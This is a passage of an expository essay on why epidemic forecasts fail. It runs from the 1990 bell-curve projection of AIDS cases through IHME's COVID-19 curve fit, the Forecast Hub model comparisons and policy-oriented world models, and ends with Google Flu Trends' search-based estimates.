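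If a star suddenly lost half its mass, a planet in a circular orbit around it would escape and never return. The planet's speed satisfies v² = G·M/r, where M is the star's original mass. The speed needed to escape from a star of mass M/2 satisfies v² = 2·G·(M/2)/r, which is the same. Newton's formula predicts the escape because the star's mass is one of its variables. Kepler's ellipse has no variable for that mass. Neither does Liu's short-context network, which was trained on only one star of fixed mass, so it would keep predicting the original orbit.

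## AIDS in 1990: a bell curve fitted to an epidemic

Kepler could check his ellipses against many orbits, but an epidemic happens once, and people want a forecast while it is still growing. William Farr, a nineteenth-century statistician at Britain's General Register Office, looked for a shape that epidemics have in common. In 1866 a member of parliament warned that an outbreak of rinderpest, a cattle disease, would go on growing exponentially. Farr answered that cases were still rising but the ratio between successive four-week counts was falling, and forecast that the outbreak would end within months. The forecast was correct, as Santillana, Tuite and colleagues (2016) recount in *Relatedness of the Incidence Decay with Exponential Adjustment (IDEA) Model...*. Later epidemiologists, notably John Brownlee, put the idea into mathematical form. Farr's law is the rule that an epidemic rises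 and falls symmetrically, along a bell curve.

In March 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California applied Farr's law to AIDS in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Langmuir had been chief epidemiologist of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC). They used annual counts of new US cases from 1982 to 1987 to project a peak in 1988 and a total of about 200,000 cases. By the end of 2000, health departments had reported 774,467 cases, according to the CDC's *HIV and AIDS* (2001).

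### How one constant produces the whole curve

The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) printed many of the yearly figures. There were 920 cases in 1982 and 19,333 in 1987, and Bregman and Langmuir projected 21,978 for 1988, 21,604 for 1989 and 18,363 for 1990. Each projection follows from the one before:

1. From 1987 to 1988, cases grow by a ratio of 21,978 / 19,333 = 1.137.
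2. Multiply that ratio by 0.8647 to get the next one, 0.983. Cases in 1989 are 0.983 × 21,978 = 21,604.
3. Multiply by 0.8647 again to get 0.850, which gives 18,363 cases in 1990.

Repeating this step five more times gives 921 cases in 1995, the figure they published. Multiplying a ratio by the same number every year takes the same amount off its logarithm, so the logarithm of the case count follows a parabola. The count itself is then

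cases = exp(−At² + Bt + C)

which is a bell curve. The constant 0.8647 sets A, and so the curve's width. The yearly figures add up to only about 146,000, so the published total of 200,000 presumably includes an allowance for cases missing from the counts.

### What happened

The right-hand column below comes from a CDC table, *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group, through December 1999*, and covers adults and adolescents:

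| Year | Bregman and Langmuir | Cases diagnosed, as counted in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 19,333 (data) | 28,564 |
| 1988 | 21,978 | 35,447 |
| 1989 | 21,604 | 42,674 |
| 1990 | 18,363 | 48,634 |
| 1995 | 921 | 68,505 |

The two columns count slightly different things. They already differ in 1987, because the CDC had corrected its counts and widened its definition of AIDS. It widened the definition again in 1993 to include anyone infected with HIV who had fewer than 200 CD4 cells (the immune cells that the virus destroys) per microlitre of blood. In CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition* (1994), reported cases jump from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993, and more than half of the 1993 reports qualified only under the new criteria. Many of those patients had received their diagnosis in earlier years, so the change raised the counts for those years too.

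The forecast was far too low on any definition of AIDS. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Incidence* (1997) estimates that 60,620 people developed an AIDS-defining illness in 1995, excluding those who qualified on a cell count alone. That is about 66 times the projection, and still about 45 times if the projection is multiplied by 1.5 to allow for the undercount in 1987. By this measure, cases grew by only about 2% a year from 1992 to 1995, and 1996 was the first year in which they did not rise. Langmuir was right that the growth would end, but the decline came seven years late and was caused by combinations of antiviral drugs, which could not have been predicted from case counts in the 1980s. Among patients whom the CDC was following, the share prescribed these combinations rose from 24% in late 1995 to 65% in late 1996.

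### Why six points contained no decline

All six of Bregman and Langmuir's data points lay on the rising side of the curve. They showed growth slowing, as do later counts, in which the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's fell from 2.6 between 1982 and 1983 to 1.5 between 1986 and 1987. But cases fall only if that ratio drops below 1, and it had not done so in any year of the data. The predicted decline came from assuming that the ratio would keep shrinking by the same factor after it passed 1.

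The projections depend heavily on that assumption. If the growth ratio's excess over 1 shrinks by a constant factor instead, cases level off and never fall. Both rules can be fitted to the later counts for 1982 to 1987, with each constant set from the first and last growth ratios. Farr's rule gets a constant of 0.869, almost the same as Bregman and Langmuir's, and projects 37,300 cases for 1988 and 42,300 for 1989, both within about 5% of the actual counts. The levelling rule is less accurate for those years, projecting 39,200 and 50,100. For 1995, though, Farr's rule projects 4,700 cases and the levelling rule 94,000, against a count of 68,505. A test on 1988 and 1989 would therefore have favoured Farr's rule, even though its projection for 1995 was too low by a factor of 14.

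The choice of curve matters even more when there is less data. Rothenberg (1993), in *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, fitted two simple curves to AIDS cases up to the end of 1984 and extended them to the end of 1992. The straight line gave 11,068 total cases and the exponential gave 9,311,202, while the provisional count was 284,840.

### When transmission gives a symmetric curve

The SIR equations, a possible mechanism for Farr's law, also produce an epidemic with a single peak, but it falls more slowly than it rises. They assume a closed population in which everybody mixes evenly, so the epidemic declines because too few susceptible people remain. The two diseases compared earlier both grow at 0.2 per day at first, but one ends up shrinking at about 0.12 per day and the other at about 0.08. *Systematic description of COVID-19 pandemic using exact SIR solutions and Gumbel distributions*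 (2022) shows that this asymmetry increases with the reproduction number. The curve is nearly symmetric only when that number is barely above 1. At 1.1, the final rate of decline is about 6% below the initial rate of growth.

Santillana and colleagues found that an epidemic can also follow a bell curve if susceptible people remain plentiful but transmission falls by a constant factor with each generation of infections. Farr's law then holds almost exactly, and the growth ratio shrinks by that same factor. Farr similarly believed that the infectious matter lost strength each time it passed through a body. People taking more and more care would have the same effect. The causes can't be told apart from the curve alone, but a government would need to know which was at work, since an epidemic held down by caution can return when people relax.

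Santillana and colleagues consider this vagueness a strength for short-term forecasting, because nobody can measure fear or changes in behaviour during an outbreak. Their version of the rule gave reasonable near-term projections for several recent epidemics, but it stops matching an SIR model once a large share of the population has caught the disease.

AIDS broke the conditions for a symmetric SIR curve in several ways:

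- The population was not closed. New people kept entering the groups at risk, and HIV infection lasts for life, whereas the Institute for Disease Modeling limits the closed SIR model to short, non-fatal infections.
- People did not mix evenly. Rothenberg describes simulations by James Hyman and Ann Stanley in which random mixing of sexual partners brought rapid growth and saturation. When people mostly chose partners like themselves, growth was much slower, and those at lowest risk were still uninfected after 40 years.
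- The counts were of AIDS diagnoses, which follow infection by many years. Some people fall ill much later than others, and this stretches out the falling side of the curve even if infections themselves rise and fall symmetrically.

### The people already infected

Alongside the paper, the journal printed two critical editorials by researchers at the CDC and the National Cancer Institute and their colleagues. Its editor, George Lundberg, told reporters that three expert reviewers had urged publication and that there was "at least a possibility" that the approach was right.

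The most damaging objection was about people who were infected but not yet ill. Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, recalls that a survey in the late 1980s had put the number of infected Americans at about five times Bregman and Langmuir's projected total of 200,000 AIDS cases, or about a million people. For the projection to hold, at least four in five of those already infected would have to escape AIDS, even if nobody else caught the virus. But researchers already estimated that, without treatment, half of infected people developed AIDS within about ten years. The survey measured a part of the mechanism that the case counts left out.

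Langmuir had reasons to distrust the official forecasts. In the *Letter from Alexander D. Langmuir to David E. Rogers* (1990), written two months before the paper appeared, he objected to a prediction of 100,000 more cases within 18 months and feared for the credibility of public health leaders. Later counts showed about 80,000 diagnoses in that time. When Marc Artzrouni criticised the paper, Langmuir and Bregman (1990) pointed out that Artzrouni's own model predicted that the epidemic would peak in the early 1990s. They also complained, fairly, that officials kept plotting the cumulative total, which can never go down.

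Bregman said in a telephone interview that the findings suggested a need to re-evaluate AIDS strategy. The forecast could not support that conclusion because it did not model transmission, so it could not show how much the decline depended on the strategy.

### Working backwards from cases to infections

Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail had introduced a method in 1986 that used the delay between infection and illness. It is called back-calculation, and it starts from the equation

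A(t) = sum over x of H(t − x) · p(x)

where A(t) is the number of people who develop AIDS in year t, H(t − x) is the number infected x years earlier, and p(x) is the share of infected people who fall ill x years after infection. Doctors count A, and studies of patients whose date of infection is known give p. The analyst then solves for H.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that nobody falls ill in the first two years after infection, 5% fall ill after three years and another 7% after four. Doctors diagnose the first 500 cases in year 3. Those patients must be 5% of the people infected in year 0, so 10,000 people were infected that year. In year 4 doctors diagnose 1,700 cases. The first group accounts for 700 of them, so the other 1,000 must be 5% of 20,000 people infected in year 1. The analyst can therefore infer 30,000 infections when only 2,200 people have fallen ill. The method's main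 weakness is that the counts up to year 4 give no information about anyone infected after year 1.

Karon and Dondero, in *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States* (1990), reported on a CDC workshop that compared several back-calculations. These gave estimates of 650,000 to 1.4 million Americans living with HIV, while surveys of blood samples suggested 800,000 to 1.2 million. The CDC settled on about a million. Using both back-calculation and simple extrapolation, it projected 52,000 to 57,000 AIDS diagnoses in 1990 and 61,000 to 98,000 in 1993, including the roughly 15% that never reached its records. Later counts, adjusted for the same underreporting, come to about 58,000 for 1990 and, under the older definition of AIDS, just under 70,000 for 1993.

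Back-calculation was not consistently better than other methods. Rothenberg compared forecasts from the 1980s of the total number of cases through 1991, which turned out to be 230,941, or 272,510 after adjustment:

| Method | Number of models | Range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a fitted curve | 5 | 185,000–324,000 |
| Back-calculation | 2 | 84,000–295,000 |
| Simulating the epidemic process | 4 | 143,000–750,000 |
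| Simulating individual behaviour | 2 | 240,000–256,000 |

Curve fitting did fairly well over this forecast period, and models that simulated the epidemic process gave the widest range. The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, did worse by trying to correct the forecasts. Its *Aids Forecasting* (1989) concluded that they were too low and that 300,000 to 480,000 cases was more realistic.

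Back-calculation could also look more accurate than it was. In 1989 Brookmeyer and Damiano projected 287,100 cases by the end of 1992 if nobody caught the virus after July 1987, and 330,600 if infections continued at a constant rate. The first figure almost equals the provisional count of 284,840, but people were still catching the virus, at least 40,000 a year by the CDC's estimate. The count also included cases under the broader 1987 definition, which the projection left out.

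The hardest problem was that p(x) might be changing. In mid-1987, the year Bregman and Langmuir's data ended, growth in cases slowed abruptly, mostly among gay men. One group, which included Gail, calculated that the new drug zidovudine (AZT), given to 5,000 to 7,000 men with badly damaged immune systems, could explain the slowdown by delaying their illness. Bloom and Glied (1992), in *Projecting the Number of New AIDS Cases in the U.S.*, found no evidence for this and attributed the excessive forecasts of the time mainly to a large fall in new infections among gay men from 1983–85 onwards. If AZT had delayed illness, the missing cases would appear later, whereas fewer infections would mean fewer cases in total.

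Japan's forecasts are an example of how a mechanistic model is little help when its inputs are wrong. A health ministry working group used a realistic delay between infection and AIDS, but it assumed that infections would grow in a straight line. It also estimated how many infections went unreported from the share of AIDS patients who had already tested positive, which is a different quantity. Nishiura found that the group's forecasts were clearly too high for all three routes of transmission studied. Even so, they became the figures people most often treated as official.

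### A forecast cited as a theory

Specialists quickly rejected the American projection, and Nishiura thinks it did little harm to public health. But people outside the field kept citing it. A policy review listed it among other forecasts as "a more conservative estimate". Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist who denied that HIV causes AIDS, cited it in 1992 and 2003, and Nishiura says he treated it both times as formal theoretical evidence of the process behind the bell shape. Others used it as a theory of why HIV infections decline. By 2003 the US had recorded more than four times the total number of cases the curve predicted.

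In 1995 another author abandoned Farr's law for an ordinary linear regression, and recommended it because it left less than 10% of the variation in cases unexplained. A straight line often fits a rising count that closely, whatever is causing the rise.

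## COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021: fitted curves against models of transmission

Thirty years after the bell-curve projection of AIDS, a model based on the same shape of curve became one of the most cited forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. It came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, which first built it to help nearby hospitals plan. On 29 March 2020 Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response to the virus, cited it at a press briefing. The philosopher Schroeder (2021) reports in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* that in early April IHME projected about 60,000 US deaths in a first wave that would slow by late April and end in May, but that 107,000 people had died by the end of May.

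### The curve and the places that shaped it

IHME fitted a curve to cumulative deaths, the total to date in each place relative to its population. The Cleveland Fed's *Two Approaches to Predicting the Path of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by economists at a regional branch of the US central bank, identifies the curve as the error function, an S-shape with three adjustable numbers:

D(t) = (p/2) · [1 + erf(k(t − m))]

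Here D(t) is the cumulative death rate on day t, p is the final death rate, m is the day on which the curve is steepest, and k sets how sharply it climbs. Deaths per day are the slope of this curve:

daily deaths = (p·k/√π) · exp(−k²(t − m)²)

This is the bell curve used in the AIDS projection, here centred on day m, so deaths have to fall at the same pace as they rose. None of the three numbers represents contacts between people or the length of an infection.

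Early counts give very little information about p. Suppose two outbreaks start with 10 deaths a day, growing at 25% a day. In one, the growth rate falls by 1 percentage point a day, and in the other by 0.8 points. On day 10 they have about 74 and 82 deaths, a gap that reporting delays could easily hide. But the bell curves peak on days 25 and 31, and total deaths are about 5,700 and 13,900.

IHME therefore took the general shape of the curve from places where the outbreak was further along. *Wrong but Useful* (Holmdahl and Buckee, 2020) describes the early model as taking the shape of the outbreaks in China and Italy and applying it elsewhere. The Chinese province of Hubei, which includes Wuhan, had the most complete curve, and parts of Italy and South Korea passed their peaks soon afterwards.

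To allow for differences between places, IHME added a variable for the timing of social distancing. Its reference case was Wuhan, which had introduced all four measures within six days of reaching 0.31 deaths per million people. IHME's website defined full distancing as strict stay-at-home orders, closed schools, closed non-essential businesses and severe limits on travel. For the US figures, IHME assumed that every state without these measures would impose them within seven days, and that all states would keep them until 30 May.

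### What the critics said in April 2020

Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, criticised the model in mid-April, when its total still looked plausible. They agreed with IHME that hospitals might run out of beds and that stay-at-home orders should continue. They objected mainly that the curve had "no epidemiologic basis". They cited the AIDS paper and warned that IHME might be repeating the "fallacy of Farr's law".

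Jewell and colleagues also objected to the places used to set the curve's shape. China had imposed stricter measures than other countries, after only 17 deaths, and South Korea had tested widely enough to isolate cases early. Only a place where deaths have already come down can supply a whole curve, and in April 2020 that meant places that had controlled the virus quickly. They doubted that these places were a good guide to places that might not.

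Hubei's death counts were suspect, and in the Italian city of Bergamo, excess deaths were several times the official COVID-19 count. Steady undercounting might not change the shape of a curve, but reporting delays make early growth look slower than it is, and IHME's method extrapolated from early growth.

The projections were also unstable. On 27 March, the model projected 10,243 deaths in New York (range 5,167 to 26,444). Three days later, it projected 15,546 (range 8,016 to 22,255). The central figure rose by half while the upper limit fell. Jewell and colleagues calculated that the model implied less than 5% of the population would catch the virus. If more people caught it, deaths could go well past the upper limits, which many people read as a worst case. They thought the model might be reliable only for short-term projections.

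### Schroeder's defence

Schroeder thinks that critics who compared 60,000 with 107,000 mistook a conditional projection for a forecast. A conditional projection is a claim about what will happen if some condition holds, and whoever makes it need not expect the condition to hold. For example, someone can sensibly say that a hurricane will probably stay at sea but would weaken if it reached land. On this reading, IHME projected about 60,000 deaths if the whole country adopted full distancing through May. The country didn't, so the actual toll cannot show that the projection was wrong.

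There is good evidence for this reading. The heading on IHME's website was "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and its paper warned that the results would not be valid unless all states vigorously enforced the measures. There is also evidence against it. IHME's director, Christopher Murray, told a reporter, "We were willing to make a forecast", and said he was surprised that most states had not imposed such measures. Schroeder, who has co-written with Murray, accepts that IHME could have explained the model better.

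The distinction is sound. Because the US didn't lock down fully, its 107,000 deaths neither refute nor support a claim about a country that did. Whether 60,000 was a good estimate depends on whether the borrowed curve describes the effect of distancing. Schroeder's only other support is a comparison with Germany, which has about a quarter of the US population and recorded 9,000 deaths in its first wave, equivalent to 36,000 in the US. That makes 60,000 believable, but because of Germany's experience rather than the curve.

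Schroeder also subtracts one figure from the other and concludes that, if the model was accurate, failing to distance caused about 47,000 deaths by the end of May. A good fit isn't enough to support this conclusion. The curves came from places that differed from the US in many ways besides the four measures, and a fitted curve doesn't separate the effect of closing schools in Hubei from the effect of everything else that happened there. The 60,000 figure was closer to an estimate of deaths if American outbreaks followed the same course as those outbreaks than to an estimate of deaths if American states adopted the four policies.

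The defence fails for the question of when to relax restrictions, which governments were about to face. The places that gave the curve its shape had responded with strict measures, and in early April hardly any had lifted them for long enough to affect the death count. The formula had no variable for ending restrictions, and its predicted daily deaths always fall to zero and stay there. Schroeder acknowledges that the early model could produce only one scenario, and says the White House misused it by citing it to recommend a short extension of much weaker measures. But a model with one scenario couldn't help anyone compare options, because a governor weighing a lockdown needs estimates of deaths both with and without one.

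### What happens when restrictions end

The SIR equations can be used to estimate, at least roughly, what happens when restrictions are relaxed. For an illustrative disease with a reproduction number of 2.5 and an infectious period of five days, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2 per day. Restrictions that cut contacts by 70% lower β to 0.15. Once 5% of the population has been infected, cases shrink at a rate of 0.2 − 0.15 × 0.95 ≈ 0.058 per day and halve every 12 days. If the restrictions then end, cases grow at a rate of 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.2 ≈ 0.275 per day and double every two and a half days. A bell curve fitted during the lockdown would match the decline but would not predict this resurgence.

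Holmdahl and Buckee warned in May 2020 that nearly every population was at risk of a resurgence. Reduced contact had slowed the virus that spring, but blood surveys showed that many people could still be infected, even in the hardest-hit places.

Modeling the mechanism of transmission did not guarantee good forecasts. The Cleveland Fed economists compared IHME's model with one from Ohio State University, which simulates infection passing along a network of contacts and which guided the governor of Ohio. The Ohio State forecasts from March were no better than IHME's at long range, and both models missed the second rise in the epidemic. The economists thought that curve fitters could respond by fitting a curve with two humps, while the Ohio State group had to work out which part of its mechanism was wrong, which is harder but might teach them why the epidemic came back.

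Within months, IHME had replaced its fitted curve with a mechanistic model, and its later releases covered several scenarios, including near-universal mask use and a steady easing of restrictions.

### Sixty-one models on the same forecasts

In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public archive where teams submitted weekly predictions in a common format. Researchers could then compare many kinds of model on the same outcomes.

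In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) used 490,210 of the archive's forecasts of weekly deaths, from 61 models. The forecasts were made between April 2020 and March 2021 for 57 locations, one to twenty weeks ahead. The researchers sorted the models by method after reading each team's documentation. About half of the groups in the archive used compartmental models, which divide people into categories as SIR does, usually with an extra category (E) for those infected but not yet infectious. About 38% used non-mechanistic methods such as fitted curves, regressions and machine learning, and 12% used ensembles, which combine the output of several models.

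Every model was measured against a baseline that predicts no change from the latest weekly count, and errors were compared only for the same place, date and number of weeks ahead. Error grew by about 8% with each extra week ahead, though the rate varied by method. Non-mechanistic models and ensembles had smaller errors than ordinary compartmental models in the short term, but larger errors beyond four to five weeks.

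Compartmental models that used state-resetting did best on average at both short and long range. State-resetting means adjusting the simulated numbers of infected and susceptible people to match the latest data just before forecasting, so that old errors don't carry over. Only 9% of models did this, so the group is small.

These results are associations, as Rahmandad and colleagues say. Nobody assigned methods to teams at random, and a team that uses state-resetting may be more skilled in other ways. When a team had changed its method, the researchers classified it by the latest method they could find documented, so IHME counts as mechanistic even though it started with a fitted curve. The epidemics in different states also rose and fell together, so a model that got the autumn 2020 peak right by luck would have scored well in many states.

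Their explanation for the reversal is still plausible. Many functions fit the past equally well and give similar forecasts for next week, but diverge after that. The rules of transmission exclude most of them. Deaths also lag infections. Most people who will die in the next week or two already have the virus, so a model can forecast deaths well over that period without modeling new infections.

### When people react to deaths

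To test which features mattered, Rahmandad and colleagues built a deliberately simple model called SEIRb, in which the "b" stands for behaviour. It has four compartments for each state, and a transmission rate that responds to recent deaths:

β = β₀ · w / (1 + a·f)^c

Here β₀ is the transmission rate when nobody is taking precautions, w adjusts for the weather, f is the death rate as people have recently perceived it, and a and c are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each state. When deaths rise, f rises after a delay, people take more care or governments impose rules, and β falls. When deaths drop, people relax and β rises again.

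This behavioural feedback can produce repeated waves, which the plain SIR model can't. Suppose the reproduction number is 2.5 without precautions, c is 1, and almost everyone is still susceptible. Each case then infects 2.5/(1 + a·f) others, which equals 1 when a·f is 1.5. When deaths are above that level, people are cautious enough for the epidemic to shrink, and when deaths are below it, the epidemic grows. The delay makes deaths overshoot that level in both directions.

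The feedback also explains why the no-change baseline beat so many elaborate models. The feedback keeps bringing the epidemic back towards the point where each case infects one other person, and at that point deaths stay about the same from one month to the next.

Each week for 46 weeks, Rahmandad and colleagues fitted SEIRb to the data available at the time and predicted deaths up to twenty weeks ahead, which gave 46,116 comparisons with actual counts. SEIRb was among the ten best models at short range and second best beyond five weeks. The other leading models at long range were YYG-ParamSearch and IHME's model, which was still called "CurveFit" after it had become mechanistic.

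They then removed one feature at a time. Without the behavioural feedback, SEIRb did worse than most of the individual models in the archive. State-resetting helped for about eight weeks, and the weather adjustment mattered more at longer range. Because everything else in the model stayed the same, these tests are better evidence than the comparison of 61 teams, though they cover one model on one set of data. The researchers designed SEIRb after the events it predicted, and acknowledge that hindsight probably helped. Their data stop before vaccination and the Delta variant had much effect on deaths.

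### The short-range record

The Forecast Hub's record shows no clear advantage for models of transmission in forecasts one to four weeks ahead. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, using a score that penalises a forecaster both for giving a wide range and for missing. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that deaths will fall between 40 and 60, and 30 people die, the penalty is 20 for the width of the range plus 40 for the miss.

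The Hub's ensemble, which combined all eligible submissions, had 39% less error than the no-change baseline and was the only model to beat it in every location. Among the compartmental models, UMass-MechBayes had 37% less error than the baseline, while UCLA-SuEIR had 37% more. GT-DeepCOVID, a neural network, had 25% less error than the baseline, slightly better than IHME's later mechanistic model, which had 21% less. Cramer and colleagues note that the best performers included both mechanistic models and models that mostly described trends.

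The models did well on average, but they tended to predict too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. The problem was worse for reported cases, which respond to new infections sooner than deaths do. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found that only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the actual counts fell inside ranges that should have contained 95% of them. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

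Assessments of death forecasts also depend on the scoring method. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, scored four-week forecasts for 2021 with a method for checking the judgement of human experts. They concluded that most models did worse than a naive baseline. Some models made accurate central predictions but estimated their uncertainty poorly, and others did the reverse.

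### A neural network trained on the equations

Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. Besides the usual penalty for missing the data, a physics-informed neural network has a second penalty during training, for outputs that break a given set of equations:

total error = error on the data + weight × violation of the equations

In an epidemic model, the equations are those of transmission, so the network should settle on curves that an epidemic could actually follow.

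Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, tested such a network against an ordinary mechanistic model that used the same equations, with 16 age groups and categories for exposed and dead people. They ran both on two simulated epidemics and on weekly deaths in London's first wave. The table gives each model's average error in forecasts of one to four weeks, as a multiple of the error from assuming no change:

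| Test | Neural network | Mechanistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemic, reproduction number 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Simulated epidemic, reproduction number 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| London deaths, February to July 2020 | 2.53 | 3.58 |

On the simulated epidemics, which came from the same equations that both models used, the mechanistic model was more accurate than the network, and both were far more accurate than the baseline. On the London data, the network was more accurate than the mechanistic model, but its error was two and a half times that of the baseline.

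The two transmission models probably did worse in London than forecasts with no mechanism because their equations had no variable for the lockdown or for people staying at home. Each time the researchers refitted a model, they gave it a single reproduction number for the whole outbreak, so the simulated epidemic could turn around only when it ran short of susceptible people. London's deaths peaked early in April because contacts had collapsed. Around the peak, both models predicted four to seven times the actual number of deaths at three and four weeks ahead.

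It is less clear why the network lost by a smaller margin. Rama and colleagues suggest that it may be more flexible when reality departs from the equations. But they had trained it to reproduce solutions of those equations, and they fitted the two models to the London data by different statistical methods, so the difference may come from the fitting. They also tested only one real wave and deliberately kept both models simple. The result doesn't show that learning from data is better than knowing the mechanism, since both models relied on the same mechanism.

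### Accurate forecasts and the choice of a policy

A forecast of deaths in California has to include a guess about what the governor will do. Schroeder points out that this makes it a poor guide for the governor, who wants to know how deaths depend on that choice. In the "most likely" scenario of IHME's later model, for example, restrictions came back whenever projected deaths in a place passed 8 per million people per day. That is a sensible way to predict deaths if governments usually act that way. But if the forecast was low because it assumed restrictions, a governor could not use it to conclude that restrictions were unnecessary.

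Models that make identical forecasts can also predict different effects from the same policy. Suppose that deaths have been level for two months. One modeller thinks that people have fixed habits and that each case infects one other person. Another thinks that people adjust to the death rate, as in SEIRb, with the numbers from the earlier example. Both forecast level deaths, and both will be right as long as nothing changes, so two months of accurate forecasts give no reason to prefer either model. Now suppose that a mask rule would cut transmission by a fifth. With fixed habits, each case would infect 0.8 others, and deaths would be down by about 90% after ten rounds of infection. If people adjust, they would take fewer precautions as deaths fell. The decline would stop when a·f had dropped from 1.5 to 1, with deaths only a third lower.

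The rule would also change the conditions under which both modellers had fitted their models. *SL-BiLEM* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of distribution shift arises just when officials most need reliable predictions, because a new policy changes behaviour and with it the patterns that a model has learned from earlier data.

In *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) propose building models specifically to answer questions like the governor's, since "forecast skill is not the same as policy usefulness". Their epidemiological world model would have a hidden state, which includes true infections, immunity, contacts and behaviour, and a rule for how that state changes under each possible action. A separate rule would turn the state into reported numbers, because policies affect reporting too. For example, a testing campaign raises the case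 count without causing any infections. Officials could then compare the results of different sequences of actions, starting from the present state. In one illustration, a simulation shares the baseline's history up to the point where it introduces earlier vaccine eligibility and stricter mask rules, and its hospital admissions then peak later and at a lower level.

Their own experiment shows how hard it is to get such a model from records alone. They fine-tuned an open language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on data from all 50 US states to predict next week's trend in hospital admissions from a state's recent figures and a proposed set of policies. Other language models then proposed policies for six weeks in the autumn of 2022, and the fine-tuned model predicted the consequences. Admissions fell by 46.5% under GPT-4o-mini's proposals, compared with 37.1% under the policies that states adopted. When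 the researchers used the simulated outcomes to revise Qwen-7B's instructions, the reduction under its proposals rose from 39.1% to 48.7%.

No state tried those policies, so the reductions are only the fine-tuned model's predictions. Governments often tighten rules because hospitals are filling up, so a model that learns from their records may associate strict rules with rising admissions, or get the size of the rules' effect wrong. A policy revised until it scores well in the simulation may also score well only because of the simulation's errors. Memon and colleagues leave tests of counterfactual validity to future work. Wang and colleagues' estimates for alternative policies held up well when tested, but only in 27 simulated experiments, where the true effect of a policy is known in advance.

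## Google Flu Trends: search terms that stopped tracking influenza

In the United States, a network of doctors reports each week what share of patient visits are for flu-like illness, and the CDC publishes the figure one to two weeks later. In November 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, a website that used Google searches to estimate the same figure within about a day. This was easier than forecasting COVID-19 deaths because the system only had to estimate the current figure, without explaining it.

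### How Google chose the search terms

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they built the system. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the US and worked out what share of all searches each one made up, week by week and place by place. They did not limit the list to queries about illness. A program then chose among them:

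1. For each query in each of nine regions, it fitted a line relating the query's share of searches to the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. This took 450 million models.
2. Each region had 128 weeks of CDC data. The program fitted the line to 96 of them, measured the correlation between its predictions and the other 32, and repeated this until every week had been in the held-back group once.
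3. It ranked the queries by their average correlation over all regions and repetitions.
4. It added up the top-ranked queries and looked for the number that best matched the held-back weeks, which was 45.

The final model had one input, Q, the combined share of those 45 queries, and one fitted coefficient, a:

ln(I / (1 − I)) = a · ln(Q / (1 − Q)) + error

where I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. A correlation is 1 when two series rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they are unrelated. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures in the weeks used for fitting, and 0.97 in 42 later weeks that had played no part in any earlier step.

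All 45 queries had some connection with illness, but 19 of the next 55 on the list had none. Several of those 19 were about high school basketball. Accuracy dropped sharply when the program added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

### Matches by luck and by season

Among 50 million search queries, some will match any short record by chance. If every query were random noise, the best match would still have a correlation of about 0.46 with 128 independent weeks of flu data. Real weeks aren't independent, because flu and search counts both change slowly. If the 128 weeks held only as much information as 20 independent ones, the highest correlation would be about 0.9.

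Requiring a match in all nine regions helps exclude chance matches, since a query that matches flu by accident in one region is unlikely to do so in eight others. It is much less effective at excluding queries that are merely seasonal. Winter comes to every region at about the same time, and again in the held-back weeks, so searches about basketball pass both tests. The CDC also provided no figures for weeks outside the flu season, so the 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions) covered only four winters. The 42 weeks of final testing added little more than a fifth winter. The correlation of 0.97 was good evidence that the queries would work in another ordinary winter.

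Researchers from Google and the CDC sorted the 45 surviving queries by topic in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). Queries containing the word "flu" made up only 2% of the search volume. Complications of flu, including the common misspelling "pnumonia", made up 42%, related diseases such as strep throat 16%, and antibiotics 12%.

### What went wrong

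In April 2009 a new strain of influenza, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States. Google Flu Trends almost entirely missed its first wave, in spring and summer. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) estimates that the system picked up about 3% of the extra flu-like illness nationally during that wave. In New York City, 14.3% of emergency visits in the worst week were for flu-like illness, while Google's estimate for the state never went above 1.4%.

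Google rebuilt the model that September, using data from the first months of the pandemic. The new version used about 160 queries, 72% of which contained the word "flu". Nationally, it followed the larger autumn wave well, but its estimates later became too high. In the best-known analysis of the system, published in *Science* in March 2014, the political scientist David Lazer and colleagues found that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates peaked three weeks late, at 10.6% of doctor visits, against 6.1% in the CDC's data. According to Google's own account, *Google Disease Trends* (2013) by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, the estimate for the week of 13 January was 10.56%, when the true figure was 4.52%.

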